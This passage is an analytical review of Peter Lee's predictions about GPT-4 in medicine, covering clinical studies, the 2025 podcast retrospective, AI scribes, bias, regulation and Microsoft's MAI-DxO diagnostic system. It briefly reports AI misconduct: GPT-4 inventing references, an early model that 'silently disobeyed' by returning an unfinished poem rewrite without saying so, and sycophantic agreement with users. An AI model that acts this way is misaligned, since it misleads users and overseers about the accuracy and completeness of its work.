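| Agrees with the report | 41% | 13 |
| Disagrees with the report | 30% | 15 |
| Unable to assess agreement | 29% | 3 |
| No majority on agreement | not applicable | 35 |

The gap between the two counts is smaller than it looks. If five doctors agree, four disagree and three can't tell, the first method adds five agreeing judgments and the second adds none. The doctors split this way on more than half of the answers. By the second, stricter method, GPT-4 agreed with the report on 20 percent of the questions, up from 12 percent for GPT-3.5.

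The *Forbes* columnist Millenson (2023) contrasted the 41 percent with the article's claim that GPT-4 gave useful answers. He was right that Lee and colleagues had given no figures. But the Stanford questions were a hard test, because doctors used the service when good published evidence was lacking, and GPT-4 could not see the patient records behind the reports. Some reports were also based on few patients. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that disagrees with the report may still be useful.

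The harm figures matter more for Lee's advice, because they bear on how well human review works. Dash and colleagues measured the doctors' agreement with Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$), which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For harm it was 0.09. If a share $p$ of all judgments are "harmful", the probability that a second doctor objects to an answer that a first doctor has called harmful is

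$$p + \kappa(1-p) \approx 0.08 + 0.09 \times 0.92 \approx 0.16,$$

where 0.08 is the approximate share for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. So when one doctor saw a danger, another doctor would have seen it only about one time in six. Part of the reason is that they had different ideas of harm, and not all of them counted an invented reference. Even so, what a single reviewer catches seems to depend a great deal on who the reviewer is.

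Nine of GPT-4's 66 answers contained an invented reference, compared with two of GPT-3.5's. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which combined GPT-4 with web search, invented no references when it answered the same questions in its most precise mode. The Stanford HAI post also reports that GPT-4 worded its answers very differently when the researchers repeated a question on other days. The advice did not always change with the wording. Both of the printed answers about ibuprofen say that any effect on blood sugar is too small to matter for most patients.

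The researchers had interests on both sides. Two worked at Microsoft and collected GPT-4's answers. Millenson points out that two others had co-founded a company that sells a service similar to the Stanford one.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

The Stanford study judged GPT-4's answers, but Lee's hopes rested on doctors and AI working together. Ethan Goh, one of the Stanford researchers, tested that combination with other colleagues in a randomized trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024. They gave doctors written case reports to diagnose. One group could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other had only the usual resources. The researchers scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

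According to a news report quoted by Human Progress, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on average, slightly more than the doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 90 percent. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist who helped design the study, had been confident the chatbot would help and said he was "shocked".

Doctors would have gained about 14 points by copying the answers GPT-4 gave on its own. Either their own prompts produced worse answers, or they got good answers and did not use them. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Doctors would need training in how to use the tool in the first case, and a better sense of when to trust it in the second.

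Lee treats the doctor as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but this result shows that a doctor can also reject its correct answers. His warning to be on guard when GPT-4 disagrees may have been bad advice for cases like these.

The trial doesn't show that hospitals should drop the review. Its doctors solved cases with a chatbot available, which is closer to Lee's "second set of eyes" than to approving a finished draft, and they had no AI verifier. An average of 90 percent is also consistent with a few dangerous answers that a doctor would have stopped. As with exam questions, someone had already picked out the relevant facts in each case.

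Other research on GPT-4 from the same period has similar limits. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) describes a study by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues at Rodman's hospital, who ran selected cases through GPT-4 in August 2023. GPT-4 scored higher than doctors on a scale designed to grade doctors' reasoning, but the study did not test doctors and GPT-4 working together.

Goh and Rodman have since urged caution about such results. In January 2026 they helped lead a report on the state of clinical AI. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026), which introduces the report, many claims of "superhuman" performance come from narrow tests that don't reflect the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

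## What he revised in 2025 and how his predictions had fared by 2026

Two years after the book came out, Lee used a podcast series, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, to ask what the book had got right and wrong. Microsoft Research released an introduction and eleven episodes between March and August 2025. Lee interviewed doctors, software developers, economists and medical students, and met Goldberg and Kohane twice to discuss their views. Much of the criticism came in the fourth episode, *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health* (Lee, Ravitsky and colleagues), which featured a bioethicist, a dermatologist and an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine.

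The review was friendly, since Lee's employer produced it and the guests included Bill Gates, Sébastien Bubeck (who had written the journal article with Lee and since moved to OpenAI), and a Microsoft colleague. Even so, Lee volunteered many mistakes.

In the introduction, Lee also says more about his early doubts, describing "nine stages of AI grief" but naming only seven. At first he did not believe what Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI told him about the model. Then he was annoyed with Microsoft colleagues who he thought had been taken in, and worried that the company was about to bet heavily on it. He was amazed only after he had used it himself. According to the coauthors' May discussion, published by Microsoft Research, the idea for the book came from an email that a man who ran a clinic sent Lee days after ChatGPT's release, saying his receptionist was already using it to write after-visit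 notes to patients.

### Paperwork

Lee's safest prediction was that AI would take over paperwork. He called it "not a hugely risky prediction", since many clinics already paid people to write notes, some of whom listened in from India. By 2025, AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, were spreading quickly. Lee was surprised that hospitals paid for them. He had expected hospitals to refuse because a scribe brings in no extra revenue. That expectation was one reason he had questioned whether Microsoft should make one. He would have preferred fifty other companies to build them on Microsoft's cloud.

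Lee's coauthors disagreed about whether scribes save time, and rapid adoption doesn't show that they do. Kohane said that trials had "shown no gain in time" and that doctors liked scribes because scribes let them look at the patient instead of the screen. Goldberg had heard from doctors who no longer finished their notes at home in the evening. She had also watched a doctor try two scribes on a patient who talked for half an hour, much of it about a vacation, and both picked out what mattered medically. Her stories shouldn't outweigh the trials, because people who like a tool easily overestimate how much it helps them.

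Kohane suggested that the trials might mislead because doctors check every note meticulously when they know researchers are watching, and check less when nobody is, "for the better and for the worse". If he is right, some of the time doctors save in ordinary use comes from skipping the review that Lee regards as the main safeguard.

One guest's results contradicted Lee's expectations more directly. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health ran a controlled study of AI-drafted replies to patients' emails and found no clear gain in productivity. In the August finale, published by Microsoft, Lee recalled that he and Goldberg had been "puzzled" by this. Kohane was less surprised, because although the drafts were longer and friendlier than doctors' own replies, a doctor who reads them properly may save no time. The 2023 article raised the question of how much fact-checking GPT-4's output would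 need, and for emails the checking seems to take up whatever time the drafts save.

Some of the paperwork may also be useful, and a trial that measures only time saved would not show what is lost without it. Roxana Daneshjou, the dermatologist in the ethics episode, turned down an AI scribe because she thinks while she writes. More than once she has understood a complex case only while writing her notes at the end of the day. Seth Hain, who leads research and development at the medical-records company Epic, made the same point to Lee, who called it "prescient".

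Lee was too trusting of AI's accuracy. A human scribe had written in Lee's medical record that a growth on his cheek kept him from wearing a COVID mask safely. Nobody had said this in the examination room, but it secured full reimbursement for the treatment. Lee told his coauthors that he strongly suspected an AI scribe "would not have done that". The anorexia note in his own article gives little support for this, since Davinci3 added a discussion of hospitalization that never took place. Kohane said that many hospitals are losing money and will want AI scribes that help them bill for more.

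### From one doctor to a whole hospital

By the finale, Lee thought the book had been "maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient. He had seen the problem with that focus in software at Microsoft, where individual programmers wrote 20 to 30 percent more code with AI, but a team of 25 did not speed up by as much until managers reorganized it.

He wondered whether medicine could gain in a similar way. If doctors saw 20 percent fewer patients a day and used the time, with AI's help, to coordinate care, each patient's course of treatment might be half as long, and the health system might treat twice as many people in a year. The arithmetic is a little generous. Suppose that doctors have time for $C$ visits a year and each patient needs $v$ of them, so that they treat $C/v$ patients. Under Lee's assumptions they would treat

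$$\frac{0.8\,C}{v/2} = 1.6\,\frac{C}{v},$$

or 60 percent more. Even that requires half as many visits per patient. If treatment finishes sooner but takes the same number of visits, the doctors treat 20 percent fewer people. Goldberg replied that she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening anyone's treatment.

Lee also imagined doctors asking how the 500 patients most similar to the one in front of them had fared. The Stanford consultation service was already answering roughly this kind of question before GPT-4 existed. The answers depend on good patient records, which a better chatbot doesn't supply.

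### Flattery, invention and bias

Lee said that he and his coauthors had recognized how empathetic the models could seem but "missed this problem of sycophancy", the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In their defense, he said that the early GPT-4 was "anti-sycophantic" and pointed to the scolding that opens the book.

Lee's own transcripts are less favorable to Davinci3, which scolded him but played the part when he asked again. He also recalled that the early model followed instructions poorly and would "silently disobey", as when it gave him an unfinished rewrite of a poem without saying so, which isn't frank. Lee's better point is that developers who correct this fault by training a model to carry out long tasks faithfully may also be training it to agree too much.

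Goldberg asked whether developers could simply turn down the flattery, and Lee doubted it. He said even a superintelligent system would have to guess in medicine and weigh a patient's values, so it would always risk agreeing too readily or disagreeing too much, and there are "dangers in both cases".

Patients may miss the danger because they like the AI's tone. The bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky described a survey in which hundreds of people preferred AI-written replies to clinicians' replies, but were less satisfied when told that AI had written them. A clinic that cared only about satisfaction would therefore use AI and hide it, which Ravitsky rejects because patients have a right to know. While Kohane and Lee were writing the book, Kohane had warned him that the most empathetic doctors are not necessarily the best ones.

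Lee reported in May 2025 that the basic models hallucinated much less than before, but that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hallucinated more often than the simpler ones. He had also not foreseen retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents, such as parts of a patient's chart, and adds them to the prompt. When he first saw it, he thought it would solve the problem, but it "turned out to be a lot harder".

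The coauthors remembered their advice on prompts less reliably. Goldberg didn't think they had written much about prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests, and Lee said he had never been convinced it was a discipline. Yet his 2023 article included advice to develop and test prompts carefully. Kohane had just given a good reason to do so. He and his colleagues had described a short boy with lowish growth hormone to GPT-4. It recommended hormone treatment, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, when asked to act as the boy's specialist, but recommended against it when asked in a separate session to act for the insurer.

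Lee made his clearest retraction on bias. He told Daneshjou that "we underestimated the magnitude of the issue", and added later that none of the three authors had understood its full implications. Daneshjou's team had shown that image-reading programs diagnosed skin disease less well on brown and black skin, and that further training on diverse images closed the gap. The team then tested whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would repeat false beliefs about race that earlier researchers had found among medical trainees, and every model repeated some of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 advised using race to calculate kidney function, based on the false claim that muscle mass differs between races.

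Kohane was more optimistic because developers can measure and change a model's biases, whereas nobody can measure the biases of 100,000 doctors or do much to change them. His argument is strong for the model on its own, but a fair model can still widen a disparity if doctors trust it selectively. Daneshjou also described a study in which doctors diagnosed skin disease with the help of an AI that was equally accurate on all skin tones. Their diagnoses improved for patients with white skin and for those with darker skin, but in some situations the gap between the two groups grew because the doctors trusted the AI more often on white skin.

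Lee's observation in the book that GPT-4 could often spot bias in someone else's decisions held up better. A Twitter exchange with him helped inspire Daneshjou's team to build a system in which other models look for bias in an answer and the original model revises it. This system resembles the AI verifier but looks only for bias.

### Human review and regulation

In 2025 Lee still wanted a person to check AI output, and he found it "pretty validating" that the hospital doctors insisted on this. Daneshjou's rule is narrower and easier to follow: use a language model where the facts are easy to verify. She taught her nurse to list the points for a letter to an insurer, have the model turn them into prose, and check that the letter is true and contains those points. That takes far less effort than checking a diagnosis. In a 2024 survey by her team, 65 percent of dermatologists said they used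 language models in their practice. Some used them to educate themselves, which made her nervous.

Lee's view of the doctor's role had changed more. In 2023 he wanted GPT-4 to stay subordinate to doctors' judgment. Two years later he predicted that machines would increasingly replace their skills, and that patients would one day be alarmed by a doctor who tried to work without a computer. He thought people would still need human doctors because they want an authority figure they can trust. He didn't reconcile this with having humans review the machine's output. Doctors whose skills have fallen behind the machine's are poorly placed to catch its mistakes, even if their patients trust them.

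The book predicted that AI would catch errors such as wrong doses. Daneshjou told Lee how ChatGPT had found an error in the discharge papers for her daughter's broken arm. Lee was pleased but said he had expected "to see a lot more of that". He knew of no formal use of AI for this purpose in the field. Kohane thought hospitals would eventually have AI check all medical orders as doctors entered them, provided it didn't raise so many false alarms that people ignored it.

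The authors had struggled most with the part of the book on regulation. They ended up printing a conversation about it with GPT-4, and Lee doubted that any of them was satisfied with the result. Laura Adams, the National Academy of Medicine adviser, raised a proposal by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal to regulate AI as states regulate doctors, with required training, tests and performance reports. Lee had rejected a similar idea while writing the book and was still sceptical. He argued that a licensing exam can be short because examiners assume that the candidate is human, cares about life and has common sense.

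This is a good argument, but it also weakens his own evidence from 2023, because it implies that GPT-4's score on the USMLE is a poorer guide to its fitness to practise than the same score would be for a student. Lee came close to admitting this. He said the exam had been the best evaluation available when he and his co-authors wrote the book, and that evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper" since.

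Kohane proposed starting with records. His "MedLog" would store the data behind each AI-assisted decision and the exact version of the model used, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened, as they do after a plane crash. It would help with a problem Lee's article had raised, that a model can change after a hospital has tested it. But it would show a harmful pattern only after some patients had been affected. Goldberg wanted proper rules, partly because clear rules would help the industry grow. Kohane worried about rules that lock in the present state of medicine, and hoped that health-care leaders would propose their own. Lee did not back a particular scheme.

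### Step-by-step diagnosis

The strongest new evidence on diagnosis came from another part of Microsoft, its AI division. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published the division's study of a program that works through a case in stages. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report on KSL, the program, called an orchestrator, simulates a panel of clinical experts. It selects questions about the patient's history, then examinations and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses after each result.

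The researchers gave Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator more than 300 highly unusual and confusing cases. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, who could use textbooks and the internet. It also beat doctors on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions, which matters because most patients don't have the rare diseases found in journal puzzles. The tests it chose cost less than those the doctors chose, although International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the costs were estimates and the whole exercise was a simulation.

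A larger gap between the system and physicians had been public since 2025, when *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), described MAI-DxO. The system solved up to 85.5 percent of 304 cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20 percent, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). Those percentages don't apply to the doctors in the Reuters account, who could look things up. Access to reference works is likely to matter a lot in rare cases, where a doctor may never have seen the disease.

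Lee had no evident part in the work. He isn't among the preprint's fifteen authors, and in the August 2025 finale he credited it to the Microsoft AI team under Mustafa Suleyman, Dominic King and Harsha Nori. He liked that one of the simulated experts plays devil's advocate and constantly questions the others, a built-in check similar to his idea of a second set of eyes.

The study supports the claim that AI can help with hard diagnoses, but Lee hoped doctors would work with AI, and in the study they worked separately. In the podcast Bubeck brought up a trial, almost certainly Goh's, in which ChatGPT alone did better than doctors who could use it. He concluded that AI should run in the background and notify the doctor, instead of waiting for prompts. Lee found this profound but said he couldn't "decide or settle in my mind what it is". Kohane thought that giving the machine enough context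 takes more mental effort than a busy doctor can spare. If so, the orchestrator may help because it selects the questions, though a simulation can't show whether doctors would then follow its advice.

The researchers will next test how well the tool sorts emergency patients by urgency in the waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Microsoft AI had meanwhile titled its own announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a large claim to base on simulated cases.

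### Patients on their own

Lee had predicted that patients would consult chatbots more and more, and they did. Goldberg cited an interviewer's figure of 50 million medical queries a day to Microsoft's Copilot and Bing. Kohane attributed much of the demand to a shortage of doctors. He said that even trainee doctors at a leading Boston hospital could not find a primary care physician, and that someone who faces a six-month wait will ask a chatbot about a rash.

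The number of queries is evidence of demand but not of benefit. The coauthors' evidence of benefit was a handful of stories about people who were hardly typical. Daneshjou, a doctor, had already seen that the dose was wrong when she asked ChatGPT to look for mistakes. Kohane, also a doctor, gave GPT-4 the mutations found in a friend's tumour. The response included a question about whether the diagnosis was right, and the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who campaigns for patients' use of AI, has no medical training, but Goldberg called him "an off-the-charts, brilliant patient". Their stories don't show whether AI helps someone who doesn't know which symptoms to mention or when an answer sounds wrong.

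Failures are even harder to count. Goldberg and Lee were surprised that so few stories of either kind had become public, and Kohane pointed out that patients have nowhere to report a chatbot's bad advice. Goldberg also feared that AI was widening inequality, because the people using it for their health were better off and better connected.

Asked what he would do as a patient, Lee said he would use AI himself, if only to understand his chart, and would want his doctor to use it in a complex or mysterious case. But he told Adams that the "surface area of risk seems wider" when consumers use the technology, because current rules assume a trained professional is in charge. This usefully corrects his earlier emphasis on review by clinicians.

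### Lee's departure from Microsoft

In March 2026 Lee left Microsoft Research to become president of Microsoft Science, where he focused on virtual patients and laboratories. He had been cautious about such projects a few months earlier. When the cardiologist Eric Topol told him that scientists would have a working virtual cell within ten years, Lee said the optimism "took me aback". He was proud of a Microsoft program that simulates the movements of proteins, but conceded that it handled only single molecules.

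Bishop (2026) reported on October 13, in *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream*, that Lee was leaving Microsoft to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team in a new role as an AI adviser. He is to work on the physics of the car, predictive models, and how the sport's regulators might govern AI.
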